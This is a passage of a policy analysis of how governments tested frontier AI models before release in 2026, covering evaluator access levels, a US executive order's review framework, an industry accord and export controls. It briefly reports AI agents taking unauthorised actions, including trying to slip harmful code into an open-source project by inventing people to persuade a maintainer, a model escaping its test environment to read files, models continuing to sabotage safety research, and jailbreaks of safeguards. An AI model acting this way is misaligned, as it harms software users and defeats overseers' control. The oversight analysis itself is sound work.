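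| AL3 | Internal calculations, custom training methods, the filters themselves | Full internal test reports, detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | The most accurate estimate, including whether the model hides abilities and whether the developer's results hold up |

Access levels matter most when a model fails a test. An institute with AL1 access can report that it found no serious ability with the methods it tried, but it cannot say much about what fine-tuning would have revealed. A failure under AL3 is much stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability, though not proof.

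The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and models that pose little risk, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 for large jumps where the decision to release depends on the test results. Anthropic called Mythos Preview a "striking leap" and withheld it largely because of what testing showed about its hacking ability. On this scale, Mythos Preview warrants at least AL2 and arguably AL3.

According to the paper, developers could offer AL2 today, since companies have provided most of its elements at one time or another. OpenAI and Anthropic have given both institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with the filters' scores and known weaknesses. AL3 is more speculative. No outside evaluator has tried it on a closed model, so the evidence for its benefits comes from open models.

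The scale is least clear about time. It sets at least 20 business days for AL1, yet the paper describes AL1 testers as lacking the time to rerun tests or design new ones. Either the EU's minimum is too short for careful work, or the description reflects current practice, in which testers often get far less time. In 2025, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, including AISI for Sonnet 4.5, had a week or less.

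### What testers received in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview does not name the government organisations that tested the model. One outside group tested whether the model would undermine AI safety research. The group had access to two unreleased versions and could read the model's full reasoning. On 27 April, AISI published an update on its methods for this kind of test, so it was probably the tester.

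Several versions and full reasoning make up much of the model access in AL1. Anthropic's descriptions of the outside tests do not mention fine-tuning or token probabilities, which would have raised the access to AL2, and they do not give the number of days testers had. Anthropic's staff began using the model on 24 February, about 30 business days before the announcement, so the company could have given testers the EU's 20 days with at least an early version without delaying the announcement. But one outside evaluation, of the model's ability to do AI research, was "severely time constrained", and Anthropic treats the result as a lower bound.

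AISI also tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In six hours, its experts developed a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round the safeguards that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final setup that users received because the version OpenAI sent it had a configuration problem.

AISI examined GPT-5.6's safeguards and also tested its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, and how well people can monitor its reasoning, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities before the limited release on 26 June. This briefing does not by itself show that US officials tested the models.

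Anthropic gave AISI an initial period to test the safeguards on Fable 5, which was released publicly in June 2026. ThePrint reported that AISI made partial progress towards a universal jailbreak in that time. This result is hard to interpret without knowing how long AISI had. If it had two days, a determined attacker would probably get further, but partial progress after four weeks would be reassuring.

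The public record supports less about three later models:

- **GPT-6.2 Astra:** AISI published its results on 1 December, after the model's release, so the date does not show whether AISI had the model beforehand.
- **Claude Fable 5.2:** In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company promised the US government more pre-release testing and information sharing. The promise would cover later models such as this one, but it is not evidence of a test.
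- **Gemini 4:** Google DeepMind had agreements with both institutes before it released the model. They gave the institutes a way to ask for it, but they do not show who tested it, for how long or with what access.

### When a developer says no

In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites the Financial Times, whose sources described concern in the British government and at AISI. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and other companies.

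The refusal was a sharp change from a year earlier, when Anthropic described giving government researchers models at several stages of development, unpublished configurations and internal security information. The company had changed its defences in response to findings from that work.

One possible reason is that Anthropic was restricting Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations, though it had restricted Mythos 5 in much the same way and still let AISI test it. The incident that AISI reported in August may have mattered more. AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 test runs, and 17 of those actions involved Mythos 5. One agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and invented people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no real harm. Anthropic then paused some outside hacking tests.

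If that was the reason, the pause was understandable, but it came at a bad time, because AISI had just seen the previous model behave dangerously and had good reason to examine the next one. Mythos 5.1 did get some testing from outside the company. Anthropic reports that an unnamed "partner" saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity. Outsiders cannot judge how independent the test was without knowing who the partner was.

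### Changing versions and scarce resources

Even a willing developer usually gives testers a model that is still changing. Outside testers placed two versions of Mythos Preview partway through an attempt to undermine safety research. The earlier version continued the attempt in 12% of cases and the later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. An institute that tested only the earlier version would have overstated the later one's rate by about 70%.

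Andon Labs, a company that tests how models run simulated businesses, had access only to an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which it found unusually aggressive towards competitors. Anthropic expected the final version to behave somewhat better but regretted that it had been unable to provide it for testing. By contrast, testing an earlier version can easily understate the final model's hacking ability, as AISI's stronger results with a later version of Mythos Preview showed.

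Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a model may change so much during 20 business days of testing that the results no longer describe the product. A shorter test avoids this problem. A sensible compromise would be to spend most of the time on an early version and repeat the most important tests on the final one. Repeating them takes only a few days because the testers have already built and debugged everything.

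Cost limits how many times an institute can repeat a test. At July 2026 cloud prices, ten full-length attempts on one cyber range with Mythos Preview would cost $50,000 to $100,000, unless the developer waived the charge. An institute that wants to test the most capable model can't save money by using a cheaper one.

Staff are also scarce, since developers need people to supervise outside testers and are busiest just before a release. CAISI has had unstable leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. AISI was short of capacity in September because it had paused its riskiest hacking tests after the August incident.

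Neither institute can block a release. Transformer concludes that American vetting has little influence over outcomes. That seems right about whether and when a model is released, but too pessimistic about safeguards, at least in Britain, where AISI's work led OpenAI and Anthropic to make changes. Testers have the most influence when they find a problem the developer can fix quickly, and much less when the problem is the model's ability itself, which the developer wants to sell.

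### Whether CAISI had to stop publishing

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June 2026, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause publication of its assessments. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Asked about the order, a White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied it, saying that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda.

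Later accounts add little independent confirmation. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios at the White House about "reports" of the directive and asked them to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). His source was the Journal's article. Transformer states as fact that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing, but its article came after the same reports.

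CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May. The next assessments on NIST's list are of GLM-5.2 and, jointly with AISI, Kimi K3, both in July. An assessment of GLM-5.3 followed that model's release in August. All four models are Chinese, but the GLM-5.2 assessment also included American models for comparison, so CAISI was again publishing some results for American models within about two months of the reported order.

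The Journal's report of a pause is therefore credible, and nobody in the government appears to have denied it. But CAISI has resumed publishing reports on Chinese models, so "stopped publishing" is no longer accurate. NIST's list includes no pre-release assessment of an American model since the joint tests of 2024. AISI, by contrast, published its results on Mythos Preview within a week of the announcement.

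The reports on Chinese models may also have become narrower. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) cited reporting that CAISI's latest evaluations no longer covered content manipulation. Transformer reports that in May the department removed, without explanation, the section of its website about the Google, Microsoft and xAI agreements.

There is a case for some secrecy, because a report that explains how testers got a model to attack a network could help criminals do the same, and foreign spies could use the scores of unreleased models to decide which one to steal. But AISI's report on Mythos Preview gave success rates and described the test network without including a usable attack. According to Budd's letter, CAISI's published work on DeepSeek's security flaws helped businesses avoid unsafe models. The same reasoning applies to American models,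 which American banks and hospitals are more likely to use.

### Why developers limit access, and the replies

Developers most fear theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. OpenAI protects its weights with access controls, limits on data leaving its systems, and teams that look for intruders and disloyal staff. Giving outside testers deep access adds to the number of people a developer has to watch.

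Token probabilities can also reveal trade secrets. A model calculates its scores for tens of thousands of possible tokens from a much shorter list of internal numbers. The scores therefore follow a pattern, and an outsider who collects enough of them can work out the length of that list, which is part of the model's design. Evaluators who work with several companies might unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

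Another worry is that the findings could leak. A jailbreak that works on every request is useful to criminals until the developer fixes it. A tester could also misuse a version of the model without safeguards. Companies may worry about embarrassment too, but that is a poor reason to keep a government from learning about a danger.

Charnock and colleagues reply that most of these risks have familiar remedies. Testers can connect to the model on the developer's servers, so the weights never leave. The developer can issue temporary accounts, log everything the testers do and show each person only what their task requires. Confidentiality agreements and document rooms on the developer's premises can protect written material. Bank and medicines inspectors already work under similar rules.

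A newer option is the secure enclave, protected hardware that lets testers run an agreed calculation on a model without seeing its weights. Enclaves are still awkward to use, and other privacy tools remain inefficient for very large calculations. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops such tools.

The reply is convincing for black-box access and for most of AL2, where the testers never hold a copy of the model. It is weaker for classified testing, which may require a copy inside a government system. NIST does not say whether CAISI's agreements provide for such a copy. If they do, the company depends on the government's security as well as its own.

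Fear of leaks is a weak reason for a developer to refuse a few vetted government testers if it already accepts that risk by sharing models widely with partners. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April, and unauthorised users reached it that month through a vendor's systems. Since August, developers have had a stronger argument that a test can itself cause harm, as AISI's test did when the institute gave Mythos 5 access to the internet.

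## The US framework for review before release

Neither CAISI nor the companies it works with have published a deadline for developers to hand over new models. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives US officials a second way to examine models, with a clearer starting point. A developer can voluntarily let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other chosen organisations. Officials finished the detailed rules by 1 August, but the White House has not published them.

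### Section 3, step by step

In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a test of models' hacking ability and design a framework for developers. They had to consult several other officials, including the director of NIST, so NIST, which is CAISI's parent body, had only an advisory role.

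Officials use a classified benchmark to measure "advanced cyber capabilities", which the order does not define, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Because the level is based on test performance, a developer cannot tell from its training plans whether the finished model will qualify.

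The NSA's director makes the decision after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The phrase "such a determination" is a little loose and could mean setting the level or judging a particular model. Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, writing in the firm's WSGR Data Advisor, take it to include judgments about particular models. They expect the process to run like a classified intelligence function, without the openness of public rulemaking.

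A designation has little effect by itself, because the developer may still decline to hand over the model, which the NSA needs to run its benchmark. A developer can also ask the government whether a model still under development would qualify. The order sets no deadline for the answer, and the 30-day period applies only to models that already qualify, so the whole process could take much longer than a month.

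Once a model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The framework has to include rules on confidentiality, security, disloyal insiders, intellectual property and use. The rules on use could be the hardest to agree on, because the NSA wants such models for its own work as well as for testing. A developer might accept a month of tests but object if the agency then kept the model for operations against foreign networks. The order leaves this question to the framework.

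The developer and the government then choose together which trusted partners get the model early. The stated aims are secure innovation and better protection of critical infrastructure. Officials could ask to include power companies, water utilities and hospitals, which were missing from Project Glasswing's named partners. But the order contains no criteria for choosing partners and no rule for who decides if the two sides disagree.

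Section 3 does not authorise a compulsory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. That limit applies only to section 3, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. WSGR Data Advisor points out that a model designated for its hacking ability is a strong candidate for such controls. A developer that volunteers a model for review could therefore give the government evidence for restricting it.

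### Thirty days before partners, not before the public

The 30 days end on the date when the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Press accounts often describe them as ending at public release. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* described access for up to 30 days "before they're released", and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, wrote of 30 days "before release". The two dates can be weeks apart, because partners may have a model long before the public does.

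Here is how the timetable could work for an imagined model in 2027:

| Date | Event | Who has the model afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | The developer asks whether the model, still in training, would be covered | The developer |
| 15 February | The NSA's director designates it after tests | The developer, and any officials who needed a version for the tests |
| 1 March | The government's 30 days begin | The developer and the government |
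| 31 March | The developer releases the model to trusted partners | The partners as well |
| 30 April | The developer releases the model to the public | Everyone |

On this timetable, officials start their review 60 days before the public gets the model. If the 30 days instead ended at public release, the review would start on 31 March, the same day the partners received the model. Officials would then have no time to warn of a problem before the model left the company, and they would be choosing partners for a model they had not yet reviewed.

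The order sets a maximum for the interval from 1 March to 31 March but no minimum, so a developer could offer the government just three days. It fixes no other interval, so the developer could also release the model to the public a day after the partners got it.

Mythos Preview's release schedule would have left little time for a full review. Some Glasswing partners had the model for several weeks before the announcement on 7 April. If they received it three weeks before, on 17 March, a full review would have had to start on 15 February, nine days before Anthropic's own staff began using the model. Anthropic would have had to submit an unfinished version or make its partners wait.

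Making partners wait delays defensive work, because they include the companies that repair widely used software. These companies can't use the new model to look for flaws until the government's review ends. This is a reason to keep the review short, or to let a few software makers start at the same time as the government.

The order does not limit how the developer's own staff use the model in the meantime. A research model like the prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in might never be reviewed, because the 30 days are counted back from a planned release.

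### How the draft changed in May

The White House had planned to sign a very similar order in late May and had invited AI executives to the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that it cancelled the event after a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said publicly that he did not want a "blocker" to get in the way of America's lead over China.

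Politico published a leaked draft on 22 May. Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the text Trump signed eleven days later was nearly identical. Lennett reports one important change, a cut in the maximum review period from 90 days to 30. Some officials had earlier compared their plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves medicines, but the May draft already ruled out compulsory licensing.

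The shorter period was a large concession to developers. Ninety days is more than twice the six weeks between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement. OpenAI had a comparable model about a month after the announcement, so a developer that waited three months could easily have lost its lead. Testers lost less than one might expect from the number of days, because a full 30 days still meets the EU's standard for most evaluations.

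### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official told Axios that the agencies had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official accepted that the framework was unclassified but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day the administration went through it at the White House with a small group of companies, including those three, Meta and Nvidia. Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News.

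Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, and no named official has confirmed any of it.

| Point | Basis |
|---|---|
| Voluntary access for up to 30 days, before release to other trusted partners | The published order |
| Finished by the deadline, unclassified, and not for publication | One unnamed White House official |
| Covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks | Several unnamed people briefed on the meetings |
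| No clear definition of "state of the art" or "national security risk" | The same people, and one unnamed person who spoke to Nolan |
| Secure storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access | Unnamed sources who spoke to Axios |
| Officials from several agencies carry out the review | Unnamed sources who spoke to Axios |
| Developers should submit models as close to release as possible | Unnamed people familiar with the discussions |
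| Who the trusted partners are, and whether foreign governments can qualify | Not public |

The exclusion of open models is the most surprising item. The order applies to "AI models" without distinction, and review before release would be especially useful for open ones, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it. The framework reportedly also contains a statement that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Nolan points out that the exclusion leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most, including those of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Those companies would probably not have volunteered their models, and CAISI can test the models once they are public. The exclusion matters more for American developers of open models, who might have taken part.

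The vague definitions make the framework hard for developers to apply. "State of the art" changes each time someone releases a better model, so a model that qualifies in March may not qualify by June. "National security risk" could cover biological weapons as well as hacking, but the order's benchmark measures only hacking. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework.

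It is unclear whose access the framework limits during the review. Nolan takes the "employees" in Axios' report to be the developer's staff, which would be a major restriction, since companies use unreleased models in their daily work. But the word may instead refer to government employees, and that reading fits the order better. The order calls for protection against disloyal insiders when the government has a model, and secure storage and access logs would serve the same purpose. Only the text of the framework could settle the question.

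Asking for models close to release means the results apply to nearly the same product that customers will get. But by then the developer has usually set a launch date and promised the model to customers, so it has less time to fix a problem and more reason to play it down. Officials would also learn about a new ability later than they would from an early version. The request conflicts with the order, which invites developers to bring in models "under development".

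### Objections to the secret rules

Few of the critics object to testing itself. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, accepts that governments have good reason to review models with advanced hacking abilities, as they have reviewed other technology with civilian and military uses. But she criticizes officials for keeping almost complete discretion over how they conduct the reviews.

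She wants the government to publish which capabilities bring a model under review and what standard of evidence applies, so that a developer can predict the outcome before it finishes training. American export rules have long worked similarly. The government published the encryption key length or processor speed at which the rules applied, and kept its assessment methods classified.

The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computing used in training, which a developer can calculate before training starts. An earlier federal threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵, a tenth as many. De Mooy warns that this measure is only a rough screen, because better algorithms can make models more capable without more computing, and further training can add dangerous skills at little cost. Developers could still use a published computing threshold to know when to contact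 the government, while results on the classified benchmark would determine which models needed a full review.

Another objection is that the review has no fixed end. The order sets a maximum of 30 days but does not specify when they start, whether officials can ask for more, or what happens when they run out. De Mooy cites the delayed release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the summer as a sign that these gaps matter in practice. She proposes letting the developer release the model when the time expires, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons in writing.

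On paper, developers are already free to release a model, because nothing in section 3 allows officials to stop them. But a company that releases a model against the wishes of the NSA and the Treasury has to consider what else the government could do to it. If a rule made release automatic, the company could release its model without defying officials.

A developer also cannot appeal a designation. The order creates no rights that anybody can enforce in court, and WSGR Data Advisor notes that a developer can do little to challenge a designation when both the evidence and the standard are secret. The lack of an appeal will matter a great deal if a designation later becomes grounds for export controls. De Mooy asks for a written explanation, with sensitive details removed, and an appeal to another government authority.

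Smaller companies worry that the framework favours large ones. Three of the largest developers saw a draft, while companies that officials did not invite to the August meeting had to guess its contents. Developers of open models told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that the government appears to have approved. The choice of trusted partners may matter even more, because a software company with early access can find and fix flaws in its own products before a competitor knows the model exists. De Mooy wrote in August that about 100 organisations had been given access under unpublished criteria.

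The framework's limited scope partly answers this criticism. A small company whose models fall outside it can release them without waiting for a review. That helps developers who are trying to catch up, but it doesn't help a small security firm that wants to be a trusted partner.

Critics disagree about whether the order is too weak or too strong. Senator Bernie Sanders, quoted by Lennett, said it did "almost nothing to protect Americans" because it was voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the later framework a "de facto licensing regime" that could be more burdensome than President Biden's approach. Both have a point, because developers have few duties under the order and officials face few limits on how they use their influence. Representative Lori Trahan, who has proposed a bill on the subject, would move the work to a civilian agency where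 outsiders can question it.

### The administration's case

The administration's strongest argument is for keeping the benchmark classified. Developers could train their models on published tasks, and the tasks might also reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about.

This argument does not apply to the framework, which contains procedures and definitions. A White House official has acknowledged that the framework is unclassified. Publishing how long a review lasts, or how a hospital software company can apply to be a trusted partner, would not help an attacker.

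The administration also emphasises that developers take part by choice. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance has defended working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Companies may well be more open with officials who cannot punish them, and less inclined to withhold a model that looks dangerous. But the government weakened this argument when it used export controls in June, because companies then knew it could restrict a model whether or not they had cooperated.

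The third argument is speed. The order's opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and calls for the rapid deployment of secure technology. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents it alongside the removal of Biden-era AI policies. The agencies finished in 60 days, and a public rulemaking with time for comments would almost certainly have taken longer. That speed had some value in a year when the leading models changed every few weeks. However, officials could have published the framework on the day they finished it and revised it after comments, without delaying the first review.

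### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that works on threats to American democracy, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) lists the framework's complete text as the first item requested.

Protect Democracy sued 25 days later, on 1 September, in the federal district court in Washington. Its *Complaint* (2026) names as defendants the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, but not the NSA, whose director designates the models.

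Protect Democracy asks for the framework's text, its legal basis, the names of the companies taking part, the terms on which they do so, and the criteria for giving or refusing access to a model. It does not ask for the benchmark or the threshold, so it avoids the government's best argument for secrecy. The group argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that companies left out cannot find out why.

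The group asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an early order that would make the agencies process its requests quickly. It argues that each new model leads to more secret decisions, so an answer after a normal lawsuit would come too late. Congress also faced a 30 September deadline on legal protections for companies that share information with the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws. In its complaint, the group contrasts the government's silence with the response to the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI and two independent research groups published detailed reports within about six weeks.

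Protect Democracy's case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), is dated 2 September and lists the filings but no ruling. There seem to be no news reports of a later ruling.

Even if the plaintiffs won completely, the court would not decide whether the framework is lawful, because the lawsuit is about records. The agencies could still try to withhold passages that contain trade secrets. But publishing the records would settle questions that only unnamed sources have answered so far, such as whether a developer's own staff have to stop using a model under review.

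### The accord of 29 September

While the framework remained secret, the White House published a separate agreement with developers. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, though later White House statements name SpaceX in place of xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not on the list.

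Each company agreed to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The monitoring is meant to cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and to ensure that models do not break into systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such incidents during tests. An internal team checks that the controls work, and so does an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Both report to an independent committee of the company's board, which must make sure that the problems they find are fixed.

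This arrangement resembles a company's financial audit. It could catch problems that developers missed in 2026, such as the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. But as Mascellino describes the accord, the auditor reports its findings to the board, and the accord doesn't require anyone to show the government a model or an audit report.

The accord also created no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, though the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

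### The White House task force and its deadlines

Trump announced a task force on 4 October to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None of the four heads the NSA, CISA or CAISI.

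The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and determine what the federal government should be responsible for, according to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). It is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

The 120 days began on 15 October, when the members held their first official meeting and adopted a charter, so the report is due around 12 February 2027. They also commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers. The study's three subjects are cyber security and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control and accountability of models, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

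None of these accounts mentions a power to demand a model, test it or delay its release. The members have influence through their main jobs. Clayton, for example, oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. As a group, though, they can mainly advise the president and pressure companies.

They used that influence on 3 December, when they met the six companies and agreed dates for the accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, it will also "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee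 by then, a weaker promise than the others.

The commitments remain voluntary. They gave the companies 28 days from the meeting to hire an auditor but set no date by which the auditor must finish. The hiring deadline falls a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditor may start work before there is a settled standard to check against. Because the standards are internal, each company could set a different minimum unless the six agree on common ones at the regular meetings they promised to hold.

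### Whether officials see models sooner

Section 3 of the order can give officials an earlier look at a model, but only if the developer agrees. It could also bring in the Treasury and CISA, which did not have access to Mythos Preview in April, when the NSA was using it. The order put all three agencies in charge of designing the framework, and the review reportedly involves officials from several agencies. If CISA's staff take part, the agency could start preparing its advice to power companies and hospitals before a model reaches any outside company. Public accounts do not show whether CISA's staff use the models or only hear about the results.

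CAISI gains less, because its agreements already allowed it to test models before release. If developers follow the advice to submit models when they are nearly ready, the new review could start later than a CAISI test of an early version. The two processes would work well together if CAISI passed its early findings to the NSA, and the NSA used its 30 days to check whether the final model had become more dangerous.

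The accord and the task force do not give officials earlier access to anything, but they could help indirectly. A company with better monitoring is more likely to notice a dangerous ability and have something to report, and regular meetings give officials a chance to ask what companies have found. The White House said that at the December meeting the task force and the companies repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Officials had evidently studied those discoveries, but the statement does not show whether they learned of them before the public did.

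De Mooy has asked the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviews, how long the reviews take and how they end. These figures would not reveal secrets about the benchmark, and they would let people outside the process check whether developers are handing over their models before partners get them, which they cannot do now.

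## Government intervention in the release of Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

The US government intervened in the release of new AI models twice in June 2026, while officials were still writing the framework for voluntary review. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had come out three days earlier, and Anthropic switched both off for all users. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 organisations at the White House's request.

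### What officials knew before 9 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, which Anthropic built for the general public, passes risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards and went only to organisations that already had Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

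Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told officials the launch date several times and that they did not object. In the weeks before the launch, the US government and Britain's AISI also helped test Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that all the teams together spent thousands of hours testing and that none found a universal jailbreak.

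Some officials were also worried about who already had the restricted models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report on the growth of Project Glasswing. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that were to receive Mythos. After the administration approved the list, Anthropic told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. Other reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

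The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* advises some caution, because the newspaper's owner, Jeff Bezos, is also executive chairman of Amazon, whose warning about Fable 5 set off the government's action. If the report is right, one part of the government wanted to stop Anthropic while another let the launch go ahead. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company did not know officials saw the export of Fable 5 as a security threat.

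### The order of 12 June

Amazon's researchers reported that they had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and obtained information that could help a cyberattack. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and he did that day. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other developers. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

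The two sides disagree about what happened next. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early on 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", with no further details. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). A source close to the company denied this (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Neither side disputes that a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and that both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

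Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction, starting immediately. Most US export controls instead apply to published categories of goods and technology. Commerce had used such letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying the models to any other country or to any "foreign person", as News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) shows. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties.

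An "is informed" letter is quick to issue partly because few people have to agree to it. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they do not have to sign off on these letters. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had carried out a review.

### Why a nationality rule shut out everyone

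Under US export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The rule covers people on work or student visas but not permanent residents. The letter therefore applied to a French engineer in Chicago as well as a customer in Paris, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Asking users for passports would not have solved the problem, because many people reach a model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents as examples. Anthropic may know which business is paying, but not which employee sent a request. Because the order took effect immediately, the only safe way to comply was to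 shut the models off for all users.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that a full shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, but a partial service would have been hard to run under the terms of Lutnick's letter. When he later allowed some organisations to use Mythos 5 again, he had to name them and Anthropic as employers whose foreign staff were exempt.

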